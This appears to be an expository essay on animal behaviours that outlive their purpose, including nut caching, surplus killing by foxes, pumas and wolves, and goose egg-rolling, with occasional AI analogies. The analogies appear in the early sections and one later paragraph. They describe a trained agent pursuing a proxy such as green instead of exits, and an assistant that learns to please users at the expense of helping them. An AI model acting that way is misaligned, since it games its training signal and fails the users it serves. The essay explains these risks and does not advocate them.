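# Drives that outlive their purpose in animals and trained AI agents

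## What it means for a behaviour to outlive its purpose

In autumn a fox squirrel carries a nut away from the tree, digs a hole, tamps the nut down with its front teeth and rakes leaves over the spot. The nut may feed the squirrel in February, whether or not the squirrel knew when burying it that it would need food then.

Much animal behaviour exists because it benefited the animal's ancestors, but something else, often quite simple, triggers it today. The trigger and the benefit usually occur together. When they don't, the animal may still respond to the trigger, and the behaviour has then outlived its purpose. The same problem arises in artificial intelligence (AI), because developers also shape AI systems by keeping whatever gets good results. A system may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied a good score in training, and keep pursuing it where the two no longer occur together.

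### Function and proximate cause

Niko Tinbergen, a founder of ethology (the biological study of behaviour), argued in 1963 that the question of why an animal does something is four questions. *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct* (Beer, 2020) lists them as causation, ontogeny, adaptive function and evolution. For the squirrel, the causation question is roughly what makes it start digging now. The ontogeny question is how the behaviour developed during its life and how much of it the squirrel learned. The function question is how burying nuts affected its ancestors' survival and breeding, and the evolution question is what earlier behaviour nut-burying descended from.

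Function and proximate cause matter most for a behaviour that may have outlived its purpose. The function is the effect for which selection favoured the behaviour. The proximate cause is whatever triggers and sustains it in the animal now. The function of burying nuts is to provide winter food, but that food is months away, so something more immediate must trigger the burying. *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food* (O'Hagan, Donley and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which black-capped chickadees, small North American birds that also store food, hoard more as the days shorten. In mountain chickadees, a moderate rise in corticosterone, a stress hormone, has a similar effect.

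Selection can favour such a behaviour even if no animal ever represents the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of squirrels with no tendency to bury nuts survive the winter, compared with 55% of squirrels that inherit the tendency. The ratio of buriers to non-buriers then grows by a factor of 1.1 in each generation. If the buriers start at 1% of the population and pass the tendency on reliably, they make up 99% of it after about 96 generations. This calculation uses only survival rates and a rule of inheritance, so the result does not depend on what the squirrels know.

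A squirrel that understood winter and planned for it might do better still. *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) gives several reasons why evolution often doesn't produce that kind of planning. The paper is about biased judgement, such as the tendency to mistake sticks for snakes, but its reasons apply here too. An animal rarely has the statistics it would need to calculate the best action, and the calculation would itself take effort and invite mistakes. A crude rule may take less effort, work faster, and be easier to build from the nervous system the species already has. A population can also get stuck on a tolerable solution because every route to a better one passes through something worse.

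### How training shapes a network

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program runs the network on examples, scores the output and shifts the weights slightly to improve the score. A score that measures error goes by the name of loss, and the usual method for lowering it is gradient descent. For each weight *w*, the program works out how steeply the loss *L* rises or falls as *w* changes, and then takes a small step downhill:

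*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where η sets the size of the step. In reinforcement learning the system acts, receives a number called the reward, and the update makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. After very many such steps developers usually fix the weights and put the network to use.

The update depends on what the network did in training, so it strengthens any internal process that produced good outputs there, even one that has little to do with what the developers intended. Once the weights are fixed, the reward no longer acts on the network. It helped to form the weights, as past winters helped to form the squirrel, but the network in use runs on those weights and its current input. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an essay against building superintelligent AI, uses the squirrel to argue about what such an AI would pursue. That claim is much larger than the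 likeness between natural selection and training can support by itself.

### Drives, goals and proxies

A drive is an internal disposition to perform a kind of behaviour, whether or not the agent represents the result. A goal is an outcome that an agent represents, plans towards and can reach by new means. The difference shows when the usual means stop working or the usual result loses its value, because an agent with a goal should then change course.

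The word "drive" is associated with a disputed theory of instinct. In a 1951 book, Tinbergen described instinct as a built-in motivational system that works like a hydraulic mechanism. Critics objected to the assumption that it was innate and to the lack of any credible physiology behind it, and Beer records that Tinbergen conceded much of this. A drive in the weaker sense of a disposition requires no build-up of pressure and may be inborn or learned.

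Coal tits, small birds that hide food in scattered places, show little sign of a goal behind their drive to hide it. O'Hagan and colleagues offered captive tits plain peanut pieces and pieces made bitter with quinine. In the first experiment, with seven birds, the tits finished 71% of the plain pieces they took and only 22% of the bitter ones, so they disliked the quinine. Yet among the pieces they did not finish, they hid the bitter ones as often as the plain ones. In a second experiment, with six birds and larger pieces, they hid 55% of the bitter pieces they picked up, although they could have dropped them and gone back to the table for something better. Half an hour later they retrieved both kinds equally often, and hid about two-thirds of the retrieved pieces again.

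O'Hagan and colleagues describe the decision to hoard as compulsive, automatic and independent of the food's value. The claim of independence is somewhat too strong, because in their second experiment the birds hid 89% of the unfinished plain pieces and 64% of the unfinished bitter ones. When the team dyed the peanuts so that colour indicated taste, the three birds that had learned the colours never took a bitter piece. Coal tits can evidently use what they know about a food when they choose what to pick up, but that knowledge has less effect on what they do once the nut is in the beak.

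Fox squirrels look more calculating. In *Fox Squirrels Match Food Assessment and Cache Effort to Value and Scarcity*, Delgado, Nicholas and colleagues (2014) describe handing nuts one at a time to 23 free-ranging squirrels on a university campus in Berkeley. The squirrels carried hazelnuts, which keep better than peanuts, for about 34 seconds on average, against 17 seconds for peanuts. They spent about 42 seconds burying a nut in summer, when food was scarce, and 21 seconds in autumn. So their effort varies with the worth of the nut, even though many of the movements are innate. This isn't enough to show that they have a goal, because a rule such as "the heavier the nut, the farther to carry it" could produce much of the same pattern without the squirrels anticipating winter. Western scrub-jays come closer to planning, since they prefer to store food where they have learned that they will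 be hungry the next morning. Whether hoarding is a drive or serves a goal therefore needs to be tested separately in each species.

A proxy is something that a behaviour tracks instead of the selected or rewarded result, and that accompanied that result while selection or training shaped the behaviour. *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how toads try to catch a black bar that moves like a worm. Things that looked and moved like that were generally edible in the past, and the toad responds to the look and movement. Similarly, suppose that developers train a game-playing agent on levels where the exit is always green. Heading for green things then earns the same reward as heading for exits, and nothing in the training favours one disposition over the other.

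Decoupling occurs when a behaviour continues but no longer brings the result for which selection or training shaped it. This would happen to the imaginary agent in a new level with a red exit and a green wall if it had learned to seek green. The agent would have no trouble with that level if it had learned to seek exits. Its behaviour in training alone cannot reveal which of the two it learned.

### Four ways of coming loose

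Behaviour and result can part company in at least four ways, and each suggests its own test.

1. The animal has what it needs, but the action continues. A predator may go on killing after it has eaten its fill, which biologists call surplus killing. The obvious test is to feed the animal first.
2. The object has gone, but the movement continues. A greylag goose that is rolling an egg back to its nest may complete the motion after the egg has slipped away. Here an experimenter can remove the object halfway through.
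3. An exaggerated cue wins over the real thing, as when a bird prefers an oversized dummy egg to its own. This calls for a choice between the two, side by side.
4. The surroundings change, so that the cue no longer predicts the result. A hedgehog rolls into a ball when danger approaches, which protects it from many predators and does nothing against a car. The test is to compare the same behaviour in the old surroundings and the new.

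Real cases often fit more than one description. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* uses the example of human taste. Sweetness once went along with nourishment, but now the tastiest foods are unhealthy. Modern sweets are both an exaggerated cue and a change in the surroundings.

The examples also differ in which part of the behaviour has failed. The well-fed predator and the goose may have started acting for a good reason, but they don't stop when the stomach is full or the egg is missing. With the dummy egg, the wrong object sets off the action. The car is a real danger to the hedgehog, and only the response is wrong.

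### Purpose without intention

Natural selection has no intentions, so "purpose" needs a definition that doesn't depend on them. *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (Symons, 1990) offers one, drawing on the philosopher Richard Burian. A feature is an adaptation if it arose because some variants out-reproduced others, and its advantage over the alternatives was part of the reason they did. Having many offspring does not show that a feature is an adaptation, since they may be due to luck or another trait. By this definition, burying nuts has the purpose of providing winter food if past buriers out-reproduced non-buriers because of that food. Since this is a claim about ancestors, the behaviour can have that purpose even in a squirrel that starves.

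An animal does not fail at its purpose the way a person fails at a task. A zoo squirrel that buries nuts beside a full bowl has not misjudged its chances of leaving descendants, because squirrels don't estimate those chances.

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, use a looser vocabulary. They call any state that a system acts as if to bring about a goal, so a peahen choosing a mate has the goal of fit offspring, whether or not she represents it. This broad definition lets them treat failures of proxies in bureaucracies, brains and machine learning as one phenomenon. They open with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a bounty on rat tails to reduce the number of rats, and some residents bred rats for their tails. Those residents knew they were exploiting the bounty, but John and colleagues argue that a proxy can fail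 without anyone knowingly exploiting it. If selection or reward acts on an imperfect measure, it favours whatever scores high on that measure, including things that do nothing for the intended result. That argument seems right, and it does not depend on calling the result a goal. But using the word so broadly makes it easy to slide from "acts as if to" to "plans to", which is justified only if the system represents the outcome.

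Unlike evolution, AI training is designed by people with a purpose. Developers may want a helpful assistant but reward something easier to measure, such as users' ratings. Training then reinforces dispositions that earn the reward. Those dispositions can depart from the reward, from the developers' intention, or from both. An assistant that learned to please users at the expense of helping them would depart only from the intention.

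### When persistence still pays

A behaviour that misfires again and again may not have come loose at all. Take a rule that costs 1 unit each time it misfires and gains 20 units each time it succeeds. If it succeeds with probability *p*, its average return per use is

20*p* − (1 − *p*) = 21*p* − 1

which is positive whenever *p* is greater than 1/21, or about 5%. At a success rate of 10% the rule fails nine times out of ten and still returns 1.1 units per use on average. Someone who watched it for an afternoon might well put it down as a mistake.

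Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies similar reasoning to panic and other bodily defences. Suppose that fleeing from a noise uses 100 calories, that a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, and that flight gives complete protection. Fleeing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 100/10,000, or 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of flights will be false alarms, and that this is normal. The 99% figure applies only to noises right at the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to come from lions, so the overall share of false alarms should be lower, but it could still be very high in an animal whose defences work as they should.

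*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* reports that a handful of studies found that squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hide, apparently mostly because they forget where they put them. At a recovery rate of 30%, burying nuts still benefits squirrels if the net gain from a recovered nut is more than about 2.3 times the loss from burying one in vain, which seems likely in a lean winter. The squirrels' memory may also be better than the recovery rate suggests. Scientific American's *Do Squirrels Remember Where They Buried Their Nuts?* describes a 1991 experiment in which Lucia Jacobs and her team let eight hand-raised grey squirrels bury ten nuts each in a shared enclosure. Several days later, the squirrels retrieved twice as many of their own nuts as of another squirrel's. Jacobs cautions that the conditions were highly controlled, and the experiment tested memory over several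 days rather than a whole winter.

Even storing bitter peanuts may be useful to coal tits. O'Hagan and colleagues point out that unpalatable food may be better than none later on, and their birds did finish some of the bitter pieces they retrieved, when no other nuts were in sight.

All these calculations treat each decision as the only one. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, show that this can give the opposite of the right answer. In their model, an animal uses one unit of reserves in each time step and gains two if it forages. It dies if it forages while a predator is present or if its reserves run out, and it must build up ten units to breed. The one-decision theory implies that the animal should flee more readily where predators are common. Over repeated decisions, however, it should flee less readily there, because an animal that flees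 at every possible sign of a predator will starve, and because a postponed meal will be just as risky later. If the animal also faces a constant risk of death from other causes, then as predators go from rare to common, it should flee more readily at first and then less readily.

To show that a behaviour is an error, one would have to compare it with the animal's alternatives, over a lifetime of such decisions and in the surroundings where the animal now lives. Counting misfires is not enough, even if the count includes the harm each one does.

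## Surplus killing: hunting that hunger does not switch off

Around 1960, between 10,000 and 15,000 pairs of black-headed gulls bred each year in the dunes at Ravenglass, on the coast of north-west England, and foxes hunted them at night. Tinbergen and Kruuk (1960, *Van den Vos Reinaerde*) rarely caught more than a glimpse of a fox, but they could follow its tracks across the sand in the morning. The tracks on the beach, where many gulls slept, repeatedly showed the same pattern. A fox had trotted along, braked, turned sharply, walked slowly for a few metres, jumped and bitten a gull to death. It had then dropped the gull almost at once and run on in its original direction, and the next dead gull lay a few dozen metres further along. Even in mid-April, before the gulls had eggs to sit on, a fox could kill nearly thirty in a night and leave them lying.

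Killing presumably evolved because it brought food, and it may still serve that purpose even when a fox kills thirty gulls and eats none of them. The fox may come back for the gulls later, or it may have cubs to feed.

Hans Kruuk defined surplus killing in 1972. Under his definition, as quoted in Stuart's *The incidence of surplus killing by Panthera pardus and Felis caracal*, a predator kills prey of a kind it usually eats, but neither it nor its offspring or other group members eat any of the carcass, even though they have free access to it. A kill therefore doesn't count if a farmer chases the leopard off it. Applying the definition requires finding out what became of the carcass, and few people who come across a field of dead animals stay long enough to do so.

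### Foxes among sitting gulls

The toll at Ravenglass could be far higher than thirty. In 1962, foxes there killed 825 adult gulls, 230 of them in one night, and 1,100 young, according to a review of Kruuk's monograph on the colony. The review follows Des Forges' *Birds of Prey, by Philip Brown* in the same journal.

The foxes apparently killed healthy adults as well as weak ones. In April the dead always included females with an egg stuck inside them, which left them unable to fly and barely able to walk for half a day or so. But when Tinbergen and Kruuk opened a good number of carcasses in 1960, most were males, and many had damaged tails or had lost their legs. They thought it most likely that the males had swooped at the fox to defend their territories and the fox had leapt up and caught them.

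Panic is a common explanation for a hen house full of dead birds, but it can't be the whole explanation. The idea is that flapping and running trigger the fox's attack, and because the hens can't get out, they keep triggering it until none of them moves. Wildlife Online's *Do foxes kill for fun?* adds that foxes have sometimes broken into a coop and taken only one bird when the others stayed quietly on their shelves. The gulls at Ravenglass, however, did not panic. According to Wildlife Online's account of a paper Kruuk published in 1964, the foxes killed on very dark or stormy nights, when the gulls stayed so still on their nests that he and his co-workers could walk up and lift them off.

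Tinbergen later suggested that a fox may need "an unquenchable urge to kill on sight", because it can succeed only if it strikes the moment prey comes within reach. Kruuk gave a similar explanation in 1972. *Surplus Killing of Magellanic Penguins Spheniscus magellanicus by Puma Puma concolor* (Hombre, Arias and colleagues, 2026) summarises his view that a predator can keep catching and killing after it is full, as long as vulnerable prey is at hand.

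On both accounts, the immediate cause of the killing is prey within reach, though hunger could still make the fox go out and search. A fox that stopped searching once it was full, but still killed any prey it came across, would rarely kill more than it needed among wary prey, because it would rarely come across any it could catch. But it could kill all night among thousands of gulls that sit still in the dark.

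### The penguins of Islote Lobos

The largest recent case comes from Islote Lobos National Park, six small islets off Argentine Patagonia. Magellanic penguins breed on three of them. Twice a day, at low tide, bars of sand and sediment join the islets to the mainland for three to four hours, and a puma can walk across. Hombre and colleagues have monitored the penguins for several years. In October 2024 they found four dead adults with neck bites and no signs of feeding, and they found no more that season.

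On 20 October 2025, about 185 adult penguins lay dead among the nests on the islet of La Pastosa, and fresh puma tracks led there over the wet sand. Staff and researchers had seen no dead birds there two days earlier. The next day the team found about 190 more on another islet, Isla de los Pájaros. In some breeding pairs both birds were dead, and in others the survivor was still standing by its mate. In late January 2026, park rangers counted another 420 dead on La Pastosa in three surveys within a week, and in early February at least 166 on Isla de los Pájaros.

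Predators killed at least 961 penguins in one season, 887 adults and 74 chicks. The adults were 3.52% of the roughly 25,200 breeding in the park. Hombre and colleagues call the total a minimum because it leaves out chicks that died after losing a parent. The carcasses had deep bites to the neck, some were headless, and the predators had eaten little or none of them.

The only puma that anyone saw was emaciated and had an open fracture in its left hind leg, so this may not be a case of a full animal that could not stop killing. Rangers watched it resting among the nests in January and leaving Isla de los Pájaros in February. Given its condition and the number of dead, Hombre and colleagues think that other pumas may have taken part, but they could not tell from the tracks how many. They also do not know what set off the killing that season. The tides had given pumas much the same access in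 earlier years, and there are no data on whether the pumas' usual prey had become scarce.

So nobody knows whether the killers had full stomachs. If the injured puma killed a large share of the penguins, it badly needed food at the time, and it's unclear why it didn't eat. Pumas in general don't seem to prey on penguins regularly, which might be part of the reason. It also means the case only loosely meets the last of Kruuk's conditions.

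### Separate controls for killing and eating

Field observers can seldom tell how hungry a predator was, but experimenters can control its hunger and study each stage of a hunt separately. Zhao and colleagues describe how a mouse or rat hunts an insect: it detects the insect, turns towards it, chases it, attacks with its mouth or forepaws until the insect stops struggling, and then eats it or keeps it for later. They call everything up to the killing bite the appetitive phase, and the eating the consummatory phase. If hunger controlled both phases, a full animal would stop hunting as well as eating. If killing and eating have separate controls, a full animal might stop eating but kill as much as before.

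Adamec (1976), in *The interaction of hunger and preying in the domestic cat (Felis catus)*, tested whether eating or killing takes precedence in hungry cats. He kept six cats without food for 48 hours and then offered them six foods in pairs, to see which they ate most of in an hour. The foods were three commercial cat foods, salmon, and freshly killed rats, either warm or cooled. On later days he gave each hungry cat one of these foods, let it eat for 45 seconds and then brought in a live rat. In every case but one, in which the cat was eating its favourite food, the cat stopped eating, crossed the four feet to the edge of its shelf, leapt down and killed the rat. It then carried the rat back to the dish and resumed eating. The cats attacked no more slowly than when they had no food, even though most of them preferred the food they had left to the rat they had killed.

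Adamec concludes that hunger strengthens a cat's tendency to attack, but that this tendency takes precedence over eating. The cats had gone two days without food and had been eating for less than a minute, so his experiment can't show that they would have killed on a full stomach. It also can't rule out that they were pursuing a goal, because a cat planning for the largest possible supply of food would also have killed the rat first, since the rat, unlike the food in the dish, might escape. Tinbergen and Kruuk may have found evidence of a similar choice at Ravenglass. On a gravel flat, a fox's tracks led to the spot where it had jumped on a tern, and a freshly killed vole lay less than half a metre away. They inferred that the fox had been carrying the vole home and dropped it for something bigger.

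Experiments with rats come closer to a real test, because they compared hungry animals with well-fed ones. All the rats already killed small prey, and all of them encountered both mice and frogs. In the first experiment, the rats got an electric shock when they attacked one kind of prey, and they learned to hold back from that kind while still killing the other. In the second experiment, the rats could eat only one kind of prey after killing it, but they showed no sign of distinguishing between the two when they attacked. Hungry and well-fed rats were equally ready to attack. Hunger made a difference only afterwards, when the hungry rats were keener to treat the prey as food.

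The first experiment showed that the rats could tell a mouse from a frog and could restrain themselves when a shock was at stake. In the second, they did not adjust their killing to whether it brought a meal, and the first experiment rules out a lack of either ability as the reason. Animals that killed for food should have made some adjustment, at least when hungry. The result may not extend beyond rats that already had the habit of killing, and the experiment may have missed a small preference. Still, it is the best evidence here of a drive to kill that operates separately from the wish to eat.

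Brain studies suggest how this could work. Zhao and colleagues describe two types of neuron in the mouse's superior colliculus, a midbrain region that helps turn the animal towards things around it. One type detects prey and starts the approach, and the other keeps the pursuit on target. Injecting the colliculus with picrotoxin, a drug that blocks inhibition between neurons, causes movements that resemble biting. Other neurons run from the colliculus to the zona incerta, a region that also receives signals from the whiskers and ears, and activity along this route promotes hunting. According to Zhao and colleagues, the prey signals that reach the zona incerta are rewarding in themselves and energise the hunt. If so, a mouse is rewarded for hunting before it eats anything, which could keep it hunting when it has no appetite.

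Researchers can make young zebrafish hunt when no prey is present. A zebrafish larva begins a hunt by turning both eyes inwards, so the start is easy to see. Antinucci, Folgueira and Bianco (2019), in *Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour*, held week-old larvae in gel with their eyes and tails free and showed them small moving spots that resembled prey. Near the fish's main visual centre, they found neurons that became active when a larva began to hunt but responded little when it saw the spot and did nothing. They then made neurons in this area sensitive to light and switched them on one at a time. Activating a single neuron could start a sustained hunting sequence with nothing in view. When they destroyed these cells with a laser, the larvae became worse at catching live prey.

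Hunting has a separate switch, but hunger can still affect it. Antinucci and colleagues note that the drive to feed influences how animals hunt, though their own experiments did not compare hungry larvae with full ones.

### Killing now and eating later

A predator that kills more than it can eat today may be stocking up. On about 7 February 1991, six wolves in Denali National Park in Alaska killed at least 17 caribou, far more than they could eat at once. International Wolf Center's *What is surplus killing, and why do wolves do it?* quotes the biologist David Mech, the centre's founder, as saying that within five days, between 30% and 95% of each carcass had been eaten or hidden. By 16 April the wolves had dug up several of the carcasses and fed on them again. Scavengers may have taken a share, but the wolves clearly fed on the caribou over more than two months.

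Foxes bury food too, and they can find it again. *Food caching by red foxes and some other carnivores* (1976) combines observations of wild foxes, some of them radio-tagged, with tests on tame ones. Wildlife Online's *Red Fox Diet* gives some results from the tests, which the zoologist David Macdonald ran. His vixen recovered 90% of the food she had buried herself. When he buried another mouse within three metres of one of her hiding places, she found it only about 20% of the time. When he moved her own food by a metre, she found a quarter of it. She evidently relied on memory as well as smell. A fox that can remember where it buried food can benefit from killing more than it needs when hunting is good.

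Surplus killing can also feed other animals. *Fishing behavior in the red fox* (Tobajas and Díaz‐Ruiz, 2022) describes a male fox hunting on the shore of a Spanish reservoir in March 2016, while carp were spawning in the shallows. In about an hour and a half, he made twelve attempts and caught ten fish of around a kilogram each. He ate no substantial part of any of them, though he may have nibbled at the eggs. He carried the fish 20 or 30 metres from the water and left, hid or buried them. After 52 minutes, a female appeared and carried one of the larger carp into the scrub, and he did not interfere.

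Tobajas and Díaz‐Ruiz think the male fox was providing for a family, since it was the breeding season and a vixen with young cubs depends heavily on her mate. That seems a better explanation than surplus killing, which the first 50 minutes alone might have suggested. But the fox noticed them and left, and they saw no cubs and did not find out who ate the other fish.

Families also account for part of the killing at Ravenglass. In June 1960, Tinbergen's son Jaap discovered a den with three cubs less than a kilometre from the gull colony. Dead gulls and rabbits, an oystercatcher and a rook lay around it, and more prey seemed to be stored inside. Tinbergen and Kruuk blamed this family for the unusually heavy losses that year. They also thought that the cubs, almost full-grown by then, had joined in the killing on the beach.

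Adamec explains his cats' behaviour in a similar way. Prey is hard for a wild cat to catch, so an animal that kills at every opportunity, even in the middle of a meal, may end up with more food. The habit could also help when the extra prey is never eaten, because a predator that never hesitates might miss fewer of the kills it does need. By the same reasoning that applies to false alarms, that benefit could outweigh many wasted kills.

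### Prey that does not get away

Predators need unusually easy prey to kill on this scale, whether they are storing food or just killing whatever is in reach, and they seldom find it in the wild. Mech writes that every reported case of wolves killing wild prey in surplus happened during a few weeks in late winter or spring when the snow was unusually deep. He saw it only twice in 30 years of studying wolves and deer, and researchers who followed wolves and moose for 40 winters saw it in three of them. His explanation is that wolves are "programmed to kill whenever possible because it is rarely possible to kill".

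Domestic animals give predators many more such chances. The International Wolf Center describes a case from Sweden in which two wolves killed 40 reindeer in two weeks, including eight on one night of heavy snowfall in December 1973. To judge from the tracks, the wolves had not needed to chase most of them, and the reindeer had not tried to escape.

Stuart collected reports from farms in South Africa's Cape Province, where most of the multiple killings took place in holding pens or against fences. Leopards killed two or more animals in 76 of 104 incidents (73%), and the most they killed in one incident was 51 sheep and lambs. Caracals, which are smaller wild cats, did so in only 17 of 79 incidents (22%), with a maximum of 21 young goats. Stuart argues that farm animals have lost or never developed the behaviour that would protect them from predators, and that fences prevent them from getting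 away. The difference between the two cats suggests that multiple killings depend on the kind of predator as well as on whether the prey is trapped.

Prey can also be helpless when no fence traps them. In *Surplus killing by introduced predators in Australia*, Short, Kinnear and Robley (2002) gathered reports of surplus killing of native mammals and birds by foxes, both from when foxes first spread across the continent and from more recent break-ins to reserves and islands. Elsewhere, surplus killing tends to coincide with freak weather, synchronised births among the prey, or the season when the predator stores food. The Australian episodes did not fit that pattern, and Short and colleagues attribute them to prey whose ancestors had never met a fox and whose defences did not work against one. Dingoes, Australia's wild dogs, arrived at least 3,500 years before foxes, and the reports of surplus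 killing by dingoes mostly concern calves and sheep. Short and colleagues found no examples for feral cats, although cats are keen hunters and Adamec's cats left their food to kill.

In all these cases the predator may be hunting just as it does on an ordinary night. Normally the killing ends when the remaining prey escape, but here they don't. If prey nearly always escaped before a predator had killed too much, selection had little opportunity to favour stopping at enough. A fox in a colony of sitting gulls would then need a restraint that its ancestors rarely needed. Similarly, an AI agent that never had more than enough during training could have had little opportunity to learn when to stop.

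### What hunger still changes

In *When carnivores are “full and lazy”*, Jeschke (2007) compared how much carnivores need with how much they kill, and estimated that they reach satiation 88% of the time, averaged over 16 species of birds and mammals. If full predators searched as hard as hungry ones, excess killing of wild prey should be more common than Mech's records suggest, although the difficulty of catching prey would still limit it. The pattern is consistent with predators that search less when they are full but still respond to prey they come across.

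After a kill, hungry foxes hide the food more carefully than well-fed ones, which leave wings and legs sticking out of the ground or don't cover the food at all. Wildlife Online suggests that a glut of easy birds may have weakened the burying response at Ravenglass in the same way. If so, a full stomach can make killing more wasteful, because the fox still kills but no longer stores its prey.

Pet cats hunt even though their owners feed them, so they are useful for testing how food affects hunting. *Provision of High Meat Content Food and Object Play Reduce Predation* (Cecchetti, Crowley and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial with cats that regularly brought wild animals home. According to Cosmos' *Herding cats*, the trial involved 355 cats from 219 households in south-west England and lasted 12 weeks. Some cats got a new diet, some got a puzzle feeder, which makes a cat work for its food,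 and some got daily play. Others wore a bell or a brightly coloured collar cover. A control group with no changes let the team account for seasonal changes in the supply of prey. Because some cats hunt much more than others, the team also compared cats' hunting before and after the change.

Food with a high meat content reduced the cats' predation, and so did play. The cats' owners had also fed them before the trial, so the food result does not prove that a satisfied cat stops hunting. In Mother Jones' *Two Tricks That Could Tame Your Cat’s Taste for Furry, Feathery Critters* (2021), Martina Cecchetti raises the possibility that some cat foods contain plant protein and leave cats short of one or more micronutrients, which prompts them to hunt. If she is right, a cat with a full bowl may still need something that a mouse would supply, and its hunting still serves its original purpose. The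 same doubt applies to any experiment that counts an animal as satisfied because it has stopped eating.

The effect of play is harder to explain by diet. Owners moved a feather toy on a string for the cat to stalk and catch for five to ten minutes, about as long as an average hunt. The cat got no food from this but hunted less. A University of Exeter press release (2021) includes the suggestion that such play gives predatory behaviour an outlet. This resembles Tinbergen's old hydraulic model of instinct, but a cat would also have hunted less if it was tired or spent more time indoors with its owner. *What the Cat Dragged in* cites a study in which play was associated with more predation, and suggests that play may satisfy some cats and sharpen the skills of others. It also points out that the prey a cat brings home differs from the prey it catches.

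These findings suggest that hunting depends partly on hunger. Diet can change how much a cat hunts, and in Adamec's interpretation, hunger makes attacks more likely. The last steps, once prey is within reach, seem least sensitive to hunger.

### Carcasses that nobody watched

The rats are the clearest case of killing that is separate from feeding. They killed prey they could not eat, whether or not they were hungry, and the experimenters knew what the result of each attack would be.

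Ravenglass is the strongest case from the wild. Foxes there typically buried fewer than 5% of the adult gulls they killed, and over three years they abandoned nearly 1,500. Tinbergen and Kruuk did not know in 1960 whether foxes came back for buried prey, but some later dug up gull eggs up to two months after burying them. Crows, rooks, herring gulls and maggots stripped the exposed carcasses very quickly, so little would have been left to come back to. Most of the kills fed neither the foxes nor their cubs. The urge to kill on sight is not necessarily bad for a fox over its whole life, but on those nights it did not serve the purpose it evolved for. The Australian cases probably belong here too, although some are historical anecdotes that nobody can now check.

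There is some evidence that the pumas at Islote Lobos were not storing food. The penguins found on Isla de los Pájaros in October had been decomposing for some days but had barely been eaten. In January, rangers found 78 more dead on La Pastosa two days after counting 303 there, and another 39 four days after that. A puma living off stored kills would not have needed to kill again so soon. The pumas were therefore not killing just to eat, but whether they also killed when they weren't hungry depends on the condition of the animals, only one of which anyone saw.

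The Denali case is one of food storage, and the Spanish fox probably is too. Many of the best-known cases can't be classified as storage or not, because people interfered. Howard (2016) reported that wolves in Wyoming apparently killed 19 elk, 17 of them calves, in one night in March 2016. The elk had gathered at a feeding ground where contractors put out hay in winter. Wildlife officials then removed and disposed of the carcasses, so the wolves had no chance to return to them. In Idaho, federal agents killed a pack of nine wolves after it killed 70 sheep in one night.

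Leopards on farms present the same difficulty. In 44 of the multiple killings Stuart studied, the leopard dragged one animal away, ate part of it, and left the rest where they fell. He maintains that leopards normally return to their kills, even putrid ones, but that people who hunt them often disrupt this habit. When a fox kills hens, the owner usually clears up the bodies the next morning. Wildlife Online has collected a few accounts from people who didn't. One woman's kitchen was flooding when a fox killed six of her hens in July 2007. When she went back for the bodies the following day, they had all gone, though no one saw what took them.

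Even a patient observer could easily stop watching a kill site too soon. The Denali wolves killed 17 caribou and were still feeding on them 68 days later. A biologist who visited only on the first morning could reasonably have reported that the animals had been killed for nothing.

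## Fixed action patterns: movements that continue without their object

A greylag goose can go on retrieving an egg that is no longer there, whereas a fox that kills on a full stomach still has a gull in front of it. Tinbergen and the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz described the goose's behaviour in *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938). Egg-rolling became the standard example of a fixed action pattern, a stereotyped movement, typical of a species, that tends to run to completion once triggered.

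### The goose and the missing egg

Greylag geese nest on the ground, and an egg sometimes ends up outside the nest. *Konrad Lorenz*, a page from an online introduction to psychology, describes how a goose responds when a person puts an egg nearby. She looks at it, looks away and looks back. She moves her head towards it in several short, quick movements, then stretches her neck out fully. Next she places her bill on the far side of the egg and draws it back under her breast. The egg is not perfectly round and keeps rolling off course, so she swings her bill from side to side to correct it.

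Lorenz and Tinbergen took the egg away after the goose had begun the pull. She went on drawing her head back all the way to the nest, but she stopped making the sideways movements that had balanced the egg. Her nervous system had evidently registered some change when the egg disappeared, but this did not stop the pull.

Ethologists call the balancing a taxis, a movement that an outside stimulus steers from moment to moment. *The Judder of the Cricket* (Pellis, Gray and Cade, 2009) explains that the original idea of a fixed action pattern combined a mechanism that needs sensory feedback with one that runs without it, and that only the second, here the pull, was supposed to be fixed.

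### Lorenz's stored energy

In the classical explanation, the sight of an egg outside the nest is a sign stimulus that activates a releasing mechanism, which triggers the fixed pattern. This mechanism is a supposed filter in the nervous system that responds to a few simple features, which is why oversized dummies can work as well as eggs. Like the toad that tries to catch a worm-like bar, the goose needs no idea of the result.

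Lorenz added the idea that each instinctive action has its own supply of energy, which builds up while the animal does not perform the action and runs down when it does. The action should then be harder to trigger just after the animal has performed it. After a long wait, a weak stimulus should be enough, and eventually the animal should perform the action with no stimulus at all. Lorenz named this last case "vacuum activity" in 1937. If he was right, an animal would sooner or later perform every instinctive action, whether or not it had any use for the result.

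The British ethologist Robert Hinde criticised this model in a series of papers from 1956 onwards, which Colin Beer's *Ethology* (1964) summarises. Nerve cells do not store up impulses the way a tank stores water. If a single store of energy drove a behaviour, measures such as how soon it starts, how often it occurs and how long it lasts should also rise and fall together, but Hinde found that they often did not. When he repeatedly showed chaffinches something they mob, their response weakened, but not as it would if a tank were emptying and refilling. He had to assume separate effects lasting seconds, minutes and weeks, some strengthening the response and others weakening it.

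A 1949 conference in Cambridge had already recommended a safer term, "specific action potential", which meant only how ready an animal is to perform a certain behaviour in a certain situation. The term later became "tendency". Beer points out that some researchers then used "tendency" to explain the same behaviour they had defined it by. Saying that a bird flees because it has a strong tendency to flee explains nothing if the only evidence for the tendency is that the bird flees.

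Lorenz was less willing than Tinbergen to give up the idea. His textbook *Vergleichende Verhaltensforschung* (1978) still has sections on the damming-up of instinctive movements, the lowering of thresholds and vacuum activity.

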